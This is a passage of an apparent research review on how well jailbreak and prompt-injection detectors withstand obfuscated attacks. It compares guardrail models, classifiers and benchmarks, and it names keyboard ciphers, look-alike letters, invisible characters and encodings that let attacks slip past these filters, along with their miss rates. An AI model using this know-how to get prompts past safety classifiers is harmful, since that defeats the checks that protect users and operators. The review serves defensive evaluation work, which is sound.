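The extra training almost eliminated false positives on the purpose-written prompts, which most resembled the added examples. It did not measurably change DeBERTa-v3's results on the public prompts. DistilBERT improved somewhat on them, but its results varied so much between training runs that the gain could be due to chance. Varying the number of added examples from 100 to 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts.

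A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Before the extra training, DeBERTa-v3 scored about a third of the hard-benign prompts at 0.9 or higher. None of the trained detectors had a threshold that kept F1 above 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

This experiment changed the benign training data, but it also suggests a risk in adding obfuscated attacks to the training data. If the same script obfuscates both the training and test prompts, the detector may show a large improvement that disappears on prompts someone else has obfuscated.

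### Opposite failures on code and legal text

The domain-shift set uses ordinary spelling and formatting but covers specialised subjects, each with 250 attacks and 250 benign prompts. The benign text comes from outside collections, such as judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o-mini generated the attacks using each subject's vocabulary.

| Subject | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT false positives | Word-count recall | Word-count false positives |
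|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks about code but rarely flagged harmless code. On legal text, it caught nearly every attack but wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless passages. These results are averages over five training runs. Recall on code and the false-positive rate on legal text varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 and 20 points, respectively.

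The word-count classifier caught 91.6% of the attacks about code, so those attacks must have kept recognisable words. DistilBERT may have given more weight to the surrounding code, which looked harmless. If the prompts were long, its 256-token limit could also have cut off some instructions. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

From the table, DistilBERT's overall accuracy across the four subjects works out to about 89%. An operator couldn't tell from that figure that the detector would miss most attacks on a coding assistant and block a quarter of ordinary text on a legal service. A detector that missed 25.4% of legal attacks and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless legal text would be as accurate on that subject as DistilBERT, which has the opposite problem. The two failures also need opposite changes to the threshold, since lowering it would catch more attacks on the coding assistant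 but block even more legal text.

Accuracy on a balanced test set also understates the problem of false alarms in normal use, where attacks are rare. DeBERTa-v3 has an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set, but if one prompt in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, only 7% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

Measures of confidence that combine attacks and harmless documents have a similar weakness. Calibration error measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the true frequency of attacks. Biswas calculated it for Prompt Guard 2 on emails and tables, 778 of them harmless and 60 with harmful instructions inserted. The error was low over all the documents, at 0.062, but it was 0.907 on the attacks alone because the detector gave most of them a probability close to zero. The combined figure was low because most of the documents were harmless.

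### Applying the results to jailbreaks

*PIDS-Bench* labels all its attacks as prompt injections. About 15% use role-play, which is also common in jailbreaks, but a detector can do well on the benchmark just by recognising attempts to override instructions. The 98.8% recall on obfuscated injections may therefore not hold for obfuscated jailbreaks. Shire and Kim also didn't run the attacks against a language model, so some may have been too garbled to work.

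Generated text probably makes the attacks easier to detect. GPT-4o-mini produced all the attacks in the domain-shift and structural-shift sets and about half of those in training, so similar phrasing may appear in both the training data and these test sets. In the ordinary test set, DeBERTa-v3's F1 was 0.997 on generated examples and 0.983 on examples from public sources. The difference could be larger for attacks that people write to get past a particular detector.

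The false-positive rates on reformatted prompts assume that those prompts are still harmless. Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the hard-benign prompts before reformatting and agreed on 199. Shire and Kim checked that reformatting preserved meaning, but independent annotators did not confirm this. JSON wrapping is unlikely to change a prompt's intent. The authoritative prefix is more doubtful, since an operator might reasonably want to block a user's message that imitates a system instruction. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 91.8% of prompts with this prefix, and some of those flags may therefore not be errors.

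## Guardrails trained on obfuscated prompts

Shire and Kim trained their detectors on all three kinds of disguise that they tested, so the high recall may not extend to other kinds. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a partial check of whether training carries over to new kinds, using a small guardrail language model for Russian and English. The developer, HiveTraceLab, trained the model on eight kinds of altered text, then tested it on five of those and three new ones.

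### Familiar and unfamiliar alterations

HiveTraceLab fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a general model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 464,092 messages labelled safe or unsafe. Of these, 38,729 (8.3%) are copies of safe and unsafe messages that a script altered. The paper's figure of 11.3% for augmented data is higher because it also includes synthetic attacks and harmless rewrites of them.

The test applies eight alterations to 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests.

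| Version | In training? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| Upper case | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Letters replaced with symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
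| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The 1.6% false-positive rate on clean text mentioned earlier comes from a larger set of 4,234 harmless requests. The 5.3% in this table is a better baseline because it comes from the same requests that HiveTraceLab altered.

None of the three new alterations is a heavier version of a trained one. Lower case barely changes the text, and the error rates stay close to the baseline. Upper case changes more characters than random capitals do, but it is more regular, and the guardrail made fewer errors of both types on it. Success on these two is therefore evidence that training on a harder alteration transfers to easier ones.

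Informal rewriting changes the wording of a request, not just the spelling. The guardrail missed 31% of harmful requests in this form, far more than in any other. Some of these misses could be due to labelling, since a casual paraphrase may lose words that made the original clearly harmful.

On average, the guardrail missed 11.3% of harmful requests with alterations it was trained on and 14.1% with new ones. The second average combines two easy alterations with one very hard one, so the small gap understates how much harder an unfamiliar alteration can be.

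It's also unclear how much of the guardrail's performance comes from the altered training data. HiveTraceLab's guardrail missed 5% of the plain harmful requests and 13% of the altered ones, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a general-purpose guardrail of the same size, missed 14% and 21%. Alteration lowered recall by 8 points for HiveTraceLab's guardrail and 7 for Qwen3Guard, so HiveTraceLab's advantage may come mainly from training on Russian text. To measure the effect of the altered copies, HiveTraceLab would need to train the same model without them.

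### A mismatch between two keyboard ciphers

HiveTraceLab did run such a comparison for one kind of alteration, on earlier versions of the model. Typing Russian with the keyboard set to English replaces each Russian letter with the Latin letter on the same key. Removing examples of this cipher from the training data raised the share of harmful requests missed in that form from 35.7% to 62.6%, so the rest of the training data wasn't enough to prepare the model for it.

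A mismatch between the training and test scripts led to a more surprising failure. The training script converted every letter, but the test script left five (б, ж, х, ъ and ю) unchanged, so the Russian word for bread, "хлеб", would become "[kt," in training and "хktб" in the test. An early version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful requests written in the test cipher. After HiveTraceLab matched the two scripts and rebalanced the altered examples, the miss rate was 12.5%.

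The two versions also differed in other ways, so the cipher may not explain all of the improvement. But the five letters are uncommon in Russian, so most of each test prompt would have looked the same under either script. The early guardrail had probably learned the patterns of one cipher without learning to read text typed in the wrong layout. A model this sensitive to small differences within one kind of obfuscation could also fail when that obfuscation is heavier than in its training data.

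### Classifiers with and without altered training data

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared cheap classifiers that run on ordinary processors with neural models that need graphics chips. They collected 43,523 harmful and harmless prompts from nine public jailbreak datasets and built three tests:

- The plain test mixes all nine datasets and splits the prompts at random into training and test sets.
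- The new-source test trains on four datasets and tests on the other five.
- The altered test applies leetspeak, typos and invisible characters to the plain test prompts.

The leetspeak replaces each *a*, *e*, *o* and *s* with 30% probability. These letters make up about a third of English text, so roughly one letter in ten changes. Typos affect 15% of words, and invisible characters appear about once per 50 visible ones. The leetspeak and typos together should leave about half of five-letter words intact, so this is moderate obfuscation.

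The low-compute classifiers use TF-IDF scores for words, short character sequences or both, plus features such as the share of digits. A support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a weight, while LightGBM and random forests combine many decision trees. The neural models are Mamba-130M, which updates a running summary as it reads the text, and two transformers, DeBERTa-v3 and Google's Gemma-2-2B. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

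| Classifier | Trained on altered prompts? | Recall: plain | Recall: altered | Recall: new sources | False positives: plain | False positives: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | Apparently | 95.5% | 91.2% | 27.0% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| SVM, characters | Apparently | 95.0% | 93.0% | 24.1% | 3.6% | 7.3% |
| SVM, both | Apparently | 95.8% | 93.3% | 23.4% | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | Apparently | 95.9% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
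| Random forest | Apparently | 94.1% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Mamba-130M | Yes | 95.6% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 4.1% | 10.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Probably not | 95.5% | 86.2% | 47.9% | 3.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probably not | 97.1% | 55.7% | 66.5% | 2.5% | 7.4% |

The second column is partly inference, because Mamba is the only detector that Majhi and colleagues explicitly say they trained on altered prompts. For the lightweight classifiers, they list 27,641 altered training prompts and a separate LightGBM threshold for altered text, which suggests that they trained a separate set of these classifiers for the altered test. For the two transformers, they mention only the ordinary jailbreak training data.

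The paper concludes that lightweight classifiers are more robust to obfuscation, since LightGBM's F1 on altered prompts was 26 points higher than Gemma's. But if the transformers were trained only on plain prompts, this result could reflect the training data rather than the type of model.

An appendix supports that explanation. In it, LightGBM has an F1 of 0.35 on the altered test, compared with 0.95 in the main results. The lower score corresponds to a recall of about 21% and appears to come from a version trained on plain prompts. If so, training on altered prompts raised LightGBM's recall from about 21% to 94%, though only for alterations from the same script at the same strength.

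The two transformers had almost identical F1 scores on altered prompts (0.684 and 0.687) but made opposite kinds of errors. DeBERTa caught 86% of attacks but wrongly flagged 76% of harmless prompts, so it was mostly reacting to the alteration. Gemma kept its false-positive rate at 7% but missed 44% of attacks. A lack of altered training data can therefore cause either false alarms or misses, depending on the model.

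### Obfuscation compared with new sources

With obfuscated prompts in its training data, LightGBM lost less than 2 points of recall on obfuscated prompts and 70 points on prompts from new sources. The version apparently trained on plain prompts lost about 75 points on obfuscated prompts. Gemma lost 41 points on obfuscated prompts and 31 on prompts from new sources. Only the classifier trained on the same obfuscation it was tested on lost much more recall on new sources than on obfuscated prompts.

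The two losses aren't strictly comparable. The five held-out datasets consist largely of direct harmful requests, while much of the training data consists of jailbreak templates that wrap a request in other text. A classifier that had learned to recognise the templates would miss direct requests even if their vocabulary were familiar. The new-source test contains only 100 harmless prompts, compared with 3,196 attacks, so its false-positive rates are imprecise.

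Mamba's 97.5% recall on new sources may not be a real exception. It probably trained on the plain split, which mixes prompts from all nine datasets, including the ones held out as new sources. That split should contain about 70% of the new-source test prompts, and Gemma's F1 on that test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it trained on the split. Mamba also wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

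### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Augmentation requires the developer to choose the alterations in advance. *JailbreaksOverTime* tests a way to keep a detector up to date as attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

The detector is a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on one month of correctly labelled prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to all the earlier data, treated the labels as correct without checking them, and trained a new detector for the following week.

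| Method | Attacks missed at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (ready-made) | 13.1% |
| Detector trained on the first month only | 2.0% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 0.2% |
| Weekly retraining on correct labels | 0.2% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-labelled retraining reduced the share of attacks missed from 4.2% to 0.3%. The improvement is clearer at this rate because the fixed detector's recall has a confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points.

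Self-labelling worked here because the attacks changed slowly. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, each combined with many different harmful requests. Once the detector recognised a template, it could easily label later prompts that used the same one. An attacker who obfuscates text can make it look different every time, so self-labelling might work less well against obfuscation.

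The method did worse when the researchers changed the conditions. The figures below are again misses at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Starting data and retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week, weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week, monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week, every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
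| One month, weekly, most of the model frozen | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In the last four rows, retraining the detector on its own labels was worse than not retraining it. The researchers ran each of these experiments only once, so a difference of half a point could be chance. The much larger gap between retraining on the detector's own labels and retraining on correct ones is more convincing. Without retraining, the detector missed 2.0% of attacks whether it started with a week of data or a month, so this figure could not be used to predict which version would benefit from retraining on its own labels.

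The retrained detector also missed most attacks of types absent from its training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced a harmful response and 10% of those from AutoDAN, another automated attack. Retraining the detector on its own labels would have added most of these attacks to the training data as harmless prompts.

### When self-labelling could handle heavier obfuscation

*JailbreaksOverTime* doesn't vary the strength of obfuscation, but the same process could in principle adapt a detector from mild to heavy obfuscation. In the invented train-by-test table from earlier, a detector trained on mild obfuscation catches 68% of medium attacks and 40% of heavy ones, while one trained on medium obfuscation catches 62% of heavy attacks. If attackers moved from mild to medium obfuscation, the first detector would label about two-thirds of the new attacks correctly. Retraining on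 the attacks with those labels might improve its recall on medium attacks and prepare it for heavier ones. If obfuscation increased in smaller steps, the detector's labels would be more accurate at each step.

If attackers moved straight to heavy obfuscation, 60% of their prompts would enter the training data labeled as harmless. The detector would tend to miss the most heavily altered prompts, so training could not average out these errors as it could random noise. The detector could then learn that heavy alteration is a sign of harmless text, and further retraining would reinforce the mistake.

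Discarding uncertain labels wouldn't reliably prevent this. In experiments by Majhi and colleagues, the LightGBM version apparently trained on plain prompts missed nearly four in five altered attacks. Only 11% of all altered prompts scored within 0.15 of the decision boundary, the study's default range for uncertain results, and most of the model's mistakes fell outside that range.

Harmless altered prompts create the opposite risk, because a detector that flags them would add them to the training data as attacks and might then flag even more of them. *JailbreaksOverTime* took its harmless prompts from ordinary chat logs, so it provides little evidence about this problem.

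Self-labelling therefore works only if the obfuscation increases gradually, the detector is retrained often, and the starting detector already separates altered attacks from altered harmless text. Even then, it would often be unnecessary. If the kind of obfuscation is known, a developer can alter labelled prompts at any strength and keep the original labels, as long as the target model can still read the text. Self-labelling would be most useful for kinds of obfuscation that the developer hasn't anticipated, but the detector's early labels are also least reliable for those.

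The researchers also tested active monitoring, which judges a prompt by the responses it produces. When a prompt gets a harmful response, the system replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests and counts how many types of harm appear in the new responses. On the original dataset, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks, far more than the retrained detector.

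This approach could supply more reliable labels for obfuscated attacks, and it would automatically ignore prompts the target model couldn't read. However, another language model first has to separate the harmful request from the text around it. That step often failed when part of the prompt was nonsensical, so it might also fail on heavily obfuscated prompts.

### False alarms on harmless altered text

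Harmless users also send altered text. HiveTraceLab's guardrail flagged 17% of harmless requests written in capitals and 26% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic were altered in either way, the overall false-positive rate would rise by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. But the guardrail would repeatedly flag the same people, such as those who usually write Russian in Latin letters.

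HiveTraceLab had difficulty reducing these false alarms without missing more attacks. Rebalancing the altered training data lowered the false-positive rate for text in the wrong keyboard layout from 35.8% to 26.2%, but raised the share of harmful requests missed from 6.1% to 12.5%. Another round of training lowered the false-positive rate to 22.2%. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound harmful, it cut false alarms from 61% to 20%. HiveTraceLab rejected this version because it missed 11.6% of altered harmful requests, up from 9.7%, though some operators might reasonably accept that trade-off.

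Some of these changes may have had the same effect as moving the threshold. HiveTraceLab kept the threshold at 0.5 for every version, so lower scores overall would produce fewer false alarms and more misses. Comparing the versions at the same false-positive rate would show whether any had become better at separating harmful from harmless text.

The guardrail's instructions may also contribute to the false alarms. They list hiding a request in leetspeak or Base64 as a type of attack, although the training data includes harmless altered messages labelled safe.

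Training on altered text probably isn't the main cause of the false alarms. HiveTraceLab considered labeling its training data with a 32-billion-parameter model, but that model flagged 83% of harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while the small guardrail flagged 25%. DeBERTa, which had a 76% false-positive rate in the study by Majhi and colleagues, also seems to have been trained without altered text. Training on harmless altered examples may therefore prevent more false alarms than training on altered attacks causes. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did better than the small guardrail, flagging 5% of HiveTraceLab's altered harmless requests and missing 15% of the harmful ones, but it is more than ten times as large.

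### Inflated scores from shared scripts

Majhi and colleagues seem to have altered their training and test prompts with the same script and probabilities. LightGBM's 94% recall therefore belongs on the diagonal of the train-by-test table, where training and test obfuscation match, as do the results in *PIDS-Bench*. The researchers checked that no exact prompt appeared in both sets, but this would not detect a jailbreak template reused with a different request. Reused templates could raise recall on both plain and altered prompts.

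HiveTraceLab's overlap check searches for shared word sequences, so it can't match a test prompt to a training copy with altered spelling. HiveTraceLab's guardrail caught 99.9% of one set of Russian prompt injections, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with the training data. HiveTraceLab had also used some of those prompts to generate altered training examples.

HiveTraceLab fixed the mismatch in the keyboard cipher by changing the training script to match the test script, so the 12.5% miss rate no longer measures how well the guardrail handles a slightly different version of the cipher. The change may also have made the training data less realistic. On a standard Russian keyboard, the five letters share keys with punctuation marks, so the old training script was closer to what a person would type by accident.

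Developers could estimate this inflation by writing a second script for each kind of obfuscation and using it only for testing. HiveTraceLab accidentally ran a version of this test with its mismatched ciphers, and the early guardrail caught only 32.5% of the harmful requests.

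## Transfer between kinds of perturbation in spam and image classifiers

HiveTraceLab's accidental test changed the cipher by only five letters. Two other studies, one on spam text messages and one on images, deliberately hold out whole kinds of perturbation. They are only analogies for jailbreak detection, and the size of the effects may be quite different there. A spam filter can rely on links and phone numbers, which often survive when the spelling changes, and spam, unlike a jailbreak prompt, has to be readable to a person rather than a language model. Image classifiers have no tokeniser, so a small change to an image stays a small change in what the classifier receives. The designs still show how to check whether training on one kind of change helps with another.

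### Spam messages with nine kinds of alteration

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a small version of BERT on about 57,000 spam and non-spam text messages. They then retrained it in two ways, each time adding altered copies of a tenth of the spam. One set of copies used only two kinds of alteration, inserted letters and invisible characters, and the other used all nine kinds in the study.

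The table shows the share of spam each version caught. The gap is the share caught by the version trained on all nine kinds minus the share caught by the version trained on two.

| Change | "garden" becomes | No altered training | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all nine | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | garden | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
| Inserted letter (one of the two) | garrden | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.2 |
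| Invisible characters (one of the two) | garden (on screen) | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% | −4.1 |
| Inserted space | gar den | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.3 |
| Deleted letter | gaden | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.2 |
| Swapped letters | garedn | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Letter replaced by a similar symbol | g@rden | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% | −0.3 |
| Related word | yard | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% | −0.3 |
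| Reordering | garden (on screen, but stored in another order) | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 4.0 |
| Look-alike letters | gаrden (the "a" is Cyrillic) | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 19.8 |

Salman and colleagues put the five changes from inserted spaces to related words in the same class as inserted letters. On those five, the version trained on two kinds of change came within 2.3 points of the version trained on all nine. It was 4.0 points behind it on reordering and 19.8 points behind on look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that the robustness gained from such training is "class-bounded", meaning it carries over to similar perturbations but much less to ones that work differently.

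They attribute this to character encoding. A computer stores each character as a number, and the Cyrillic "а" has a different number from the Latin "a" though they look identical. Inserting a letter or an invisible character leaves the original letters in place, so a detector can learn to recognise the word around the addition. A look-alike letter replaces the original, and neither of the two alterations used in training replaces letters with characters from another alphabet.

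The version trained on all nine kinds of perturbation caught 99.5% of spam with look-alike letters, so BERT can learn to detect this spam. The 19.8-point gap is therefore mostly due to the training data, not to information lost from the messages.

The evidence for a sharp boundary between classes is weaker than the gaps suggest, because BERT caught between 94% and 97% of spam with the five similar changes even without training on altered messages, which left little room for a gap. A more informative measure is the recall gained from training on two kinds of change as a share of the recall gained from training on all nine. For look-alike letters, the gains were 38.4 and 58.2 points, a share of about 66%. The share was also 66% for reordering but only 50% for inserted spaces, even though inserted spaces belong to the supposedly easy class. The figure for inserted spaces is imprecise because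 it rests on a few messages out of a few hundred, but the large gain on look-alike letters shows that robustness can carry over from one class to another.

Some of that gain may come from BERT learning to flag strange characters rather than to read the altered words, because all the altered messages in both training and testing were spam. The obfuscated set in *PIDS-Bench* has the same weakness.

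The kind and strength of alteration also vary together in this experiment. The visible alterations change at most one character in each keyword on a list of common spam words. Salman and colleagues give no such limit for look-alike letters, which may have replaced far more of the text. Part of the 19.8-point gap could therefore come from heavier alteration, which did lower recall for Creanga and Dinu's detector. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to compare one Cyrillic look-alike per keyword with one symbol per keyword.

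The paper also gives conflicting sources for the altered examples used in the version trained on all nine kinds. They came from the training messages according to one passage and from the test messages according to another. If the second passage is correct, this version may have trained on some of the spam it was later tested on, which would exaggerate the gaps.

### How the tokeniser affects the classes

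How similar two changes are can depend on the detector. Salman and colleagues tested several ready-made spam detectors, including two from the same developer. Invisible characters lowered recall from 97.7% to 91.3% for the one built on DistilBERT, but from 99.7% to 17.6% for the one built on RoBERTa. A likely reason is that the standard BERT tokeniser discards many invisible characters, while RoBERTa's keeps them and splits words around them. The first detector would then receive nearly unaltered text, while the second would receive unfamiliar fragments.

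Combining detectors with different tokenisers can therefore cover some of the gaps. Salman and colleagues flagged a message if any of three detectors did: the BERT trained on two kinds of perturbation, a small recurrent network, or fastText, a simple classifier that uses fragments of words. This raised recall on look-alike letters from 79.7% to 88.6%, but it also flagged 2.9% of ordinary legitimate messages, compared with 0.3% for the original BERT. The extra false alarms are a serious drawback for a messaging service, where one could hide a bank's security code.

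### Images altered to get past filters

Several years earlier, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found narrow transfer in image classifiers. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, they trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. A network trained on uniform noise recognised objects through it better than people did, so the noise hadn't destroyed the information needed to identify them. How similar two alterations look to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other.

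Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, built a larger test from 22 alterations like those people use to get banned images past automated filters. They applied them to harmless photographs of things such as dogs, cars and clocks. The nineteen training alterations include inverting the colours of alternate stripes, rotating or swirling the picture, placing it inside another photograph, covering it with text or icons, and repainting it in the style of a famous painting. They held out three more:

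- A coloured pattern laid over a greyscale copy of the picture.
- Triangular areas with their contrast reduced by different amounts.
- The picture fitted at an angle into another photograph, for instance onto the screen of a phone.

All 22 alterations are strong. Stimberg and colleagues searched for the settings that most confused a large classifier, then weakened them until a person could recognise at least 48 of 50 sample images. The equivalent for jailbreaks is requiring that the target model can still read the obfuscated prompt. The benchmark therefore compares kinds of alteration at roughly their greatest usable strength and includes no mild versions.

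Even small networks became accurate on the nineteen alterations after training on them, but their accuracy on the three held-out alterations improved much less. Larger networks of the same design also transferred poorly. After training on all nineteen, a ResNet-200, an older type of deep network, did worse on the held-out alterations than several newer and larger models that had trained on none of the nineteen. The best of these models correctly classified about 62% of the images under all three held-out alterations.

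A more modern network trained on all nineteen gained little on the picture fitted at an angle into a photograph, even though that picture combines two of the nineteen: a change of perspective and placement inside another photograph. Training on either one alone also gave only a small improvement. David and colleagues' probe did much better on combinations of familiar typing errors. Those errors were small and mostly near the end of the prompt, so their effects may have added up in a way that the effects of heavy changes to an image don't.

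When Stimberg and colleagues added kinds of alteration to the training data one at a time, accuracy on the held-out set jumped after some additions and barely changed after others. Transfer between two kinds could also be much stronger in one direction. Training on pictures placed inside a photograph raised accuracy on pictures placed over a blurred copy of themselves by over 30 points, but training in the reverse direction raised it by less than 10.

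They also tried four training methods designed for distribution shift:

- Invariant risk minimisation looks for a classifier that is optimal for every kind of alteration in the training data at once.
- DeepCORAL makes the statistics of the network's internal features match across the different kinds.
- Domain-adversarial training removes information about which alteration an image has undergone.
- Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong.

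None of these methods clearly beat ordinary training on the held-out alterations. DeepCORAL and domain-adversarial training are both designed to reduce the divergence term in the domain-adaptation bound, but only between kinds of alteration in the training data. The network may still represent a new kind quite differently.

Stimberg and colleagues also tested the trained network on ImageNet-C, an older collection of image corruptions, each with five levels of severity. The obfuscation training helped more at higher levels, mainly for corruptions that add noise. This is mildly encouraging for transfer to heavier alteration, although a network without that training makes more mistakes at high levels and so has more room to improve.

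### Broader training data

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that newer image models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have already seen blur, noise and compression. Their success on ImageNet-C may therefore come from familiarity with those corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. To test this ability, the researchers designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture with other pictures as tiles.

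Each distortion has five intensities, the strongest chosen so that either people or a standard vision model could only guess. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on this benchmark, whereas in 2018 people did better on nearly every distortion. Models can therefore learn to handle unfamiliar distortions, though average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied widely between models. Models differed most clearly at the higher intensities, so a test with only mild distortion would have missed much of the variation.

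Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that, despite better models, simple image changes still got some unsafe pictures past all three commercial moderation services they tested.

For jailbreak detectors, this means that an obfuscation missing from the detector's training data may still be familiar to the language model it is built on. Web text contains plenty of typos and leetspeak. If a detector trained only on typos handles leetspeak, the typo training may not have helped. Experimenters also need to test a detector trained on plain prompts to find out how much the language model could already do.

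### More of the same change, or a new kind

Stronger obfuscation can give a detector more of what it has already learned to handle, or it can produce text unlike anything in the detector's training data.

| Change | Mild | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | The librray opens at nine | The librray opnes at nnie |
| Added spaces | The lib rary opens at nine | T h e l i b r a r y o p e n s a t n i n e |

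Heavy swapping produces more misspelt words, but each resembles the one in the mild version, so a detector that has learned to recognise swapped letters can apply the same skill to each of them. Heavy spacing also repeats the mild change, but it turns every token into a single letter, and the gaps no longer show where words begin. The mild version still contains several whole words and two large fragments, and learning to join those fragments may be of little use on the heavy version. Spacing out every letter is then in effect a new kind of obfuscation, as switching to an encoding would be.

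Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, provide a model for a test that could distinguish these cases. They varied both the kind and the strength of attack, training image classifiers against five types at a range of maximum sizes and testing them against all five at six or seven sizes each. One type bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong bending generally improved accuracy on strong bending but reduced it on every other type of attack. Kang and colleagues note that a test at a single size couldn't have revealed this.

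Adapting this comparison to jailbreak detectors requires four detectors for each heavy obfuscation, matched in the same way as those in the train-by-test table. One is trained on plain prompts, one on a mild version of a different obfuscation, one on a mild version of the obfuscation being tested, and one on its heavy version. The recall figures below are invented and assume that the threshold is reset for each test to allow 1% false positives on benign prompts altered in the same way.

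| Trained on | Recall on heavy swapping | Recall on heavy spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 30% | 20% |
| Mild version of the other change | 35% | 30% |
| Mild version of the same change | 65% | 35% |
| Heavy version of the same change | 75% | 80% |

Training on heavy swapping raises the plain detector's recall on heavy swapping by 45 points. Training on mild swapping raises it by 35 points, or 78% as much, while training on mild spacing raises it by only 5. The benefit is therefore specific to swapping, and it mostly carries over from the mild version to the heavy one. Much less carries over for spacing. Training on heavy spacing raises recall on heavy spacing by 60 points, but training on mild spacing raises it by only 15, or 25% as much. That is only slightly more than the 10 points gained from training on mild swapping, a different kind of obfuscation.

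The detector trained on the other change is an important control. Without it, an experimenter might attribute the whole 15-point gain to training on mild spacing, when most of it could come from training on any altered text. The detector trained on the heavy version again shows how much recall is still possible on the damaged text.

Repeating the test at intermediate levels, such as one added space per word and then two, would show where the benefit of training on mild obfuscation drops. The developer could then add examples from beyond that point to the training data. The results from Kang and colleagues are a reason to check that these heavier examples haven't made the detector worse on other inputs. The drop may come at a different level for a detector with another tokeniser.

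## Encoded prompts and the option of decoding or flagging them

A prompt written entirely in Base64 or a cipher contains no ordinary words for a detector to recognise, so training on lightly altered spelling is unlikely to help. A developer can instead decode the prompt before classifying it, flag the encoding, or check the model's response. The best choice depends partly on why the detector fails.

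### Failing to read and failing to judge

A detector may miss an encoded attack because it can't recover the message, or because it recovers the message and still judges it harmless, and the verdict is the same either way. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two failures using 980 hostile, abusive and harmless texts in Chinese. It disguises characters in two ways. Decomposition writes the parts of a character side by side, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces those parts with similar shapes from other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. Two human annotators who saw the altered forms without context still identified the original character 99% of the time.

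Wang and colleagues asked twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each text they received in both plain and altered form. The models had to transcribe the visible text, write out the intended message and then choose a label, and the researchers recorded the first step that went wrong in each response. Between 17% and 34% of responses failed at transcription, depending on how exact a match the researchers required. Another 10% to 15% failed to recover the message, and 27% to 39% recovered it but chose the wrong label.

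Judgement errors were common, but obfuscation didn't cause all of them. On a smaller, more tightly balanced set of texts, the models labelled only about 65% correctly even in plain form. Human annotators also often disagreed about the labels at first. The paired design helps isolate the effect of obfuscation because it can count only the texts that a model labelled correctly before they were altered. Across all conditions, models no longer labelled 24.3% of those texts correctly after the alteration. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

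Models lost more of their correct decisions when the alteration affected only the words that determined the label (22.7%) than when it affected only the surrounding text (18.4%). False alarms rose by about 5 points in both cases. Since the important words were unaltered in the second case, some of those false alarms may be reactions to the strange characters themselves.

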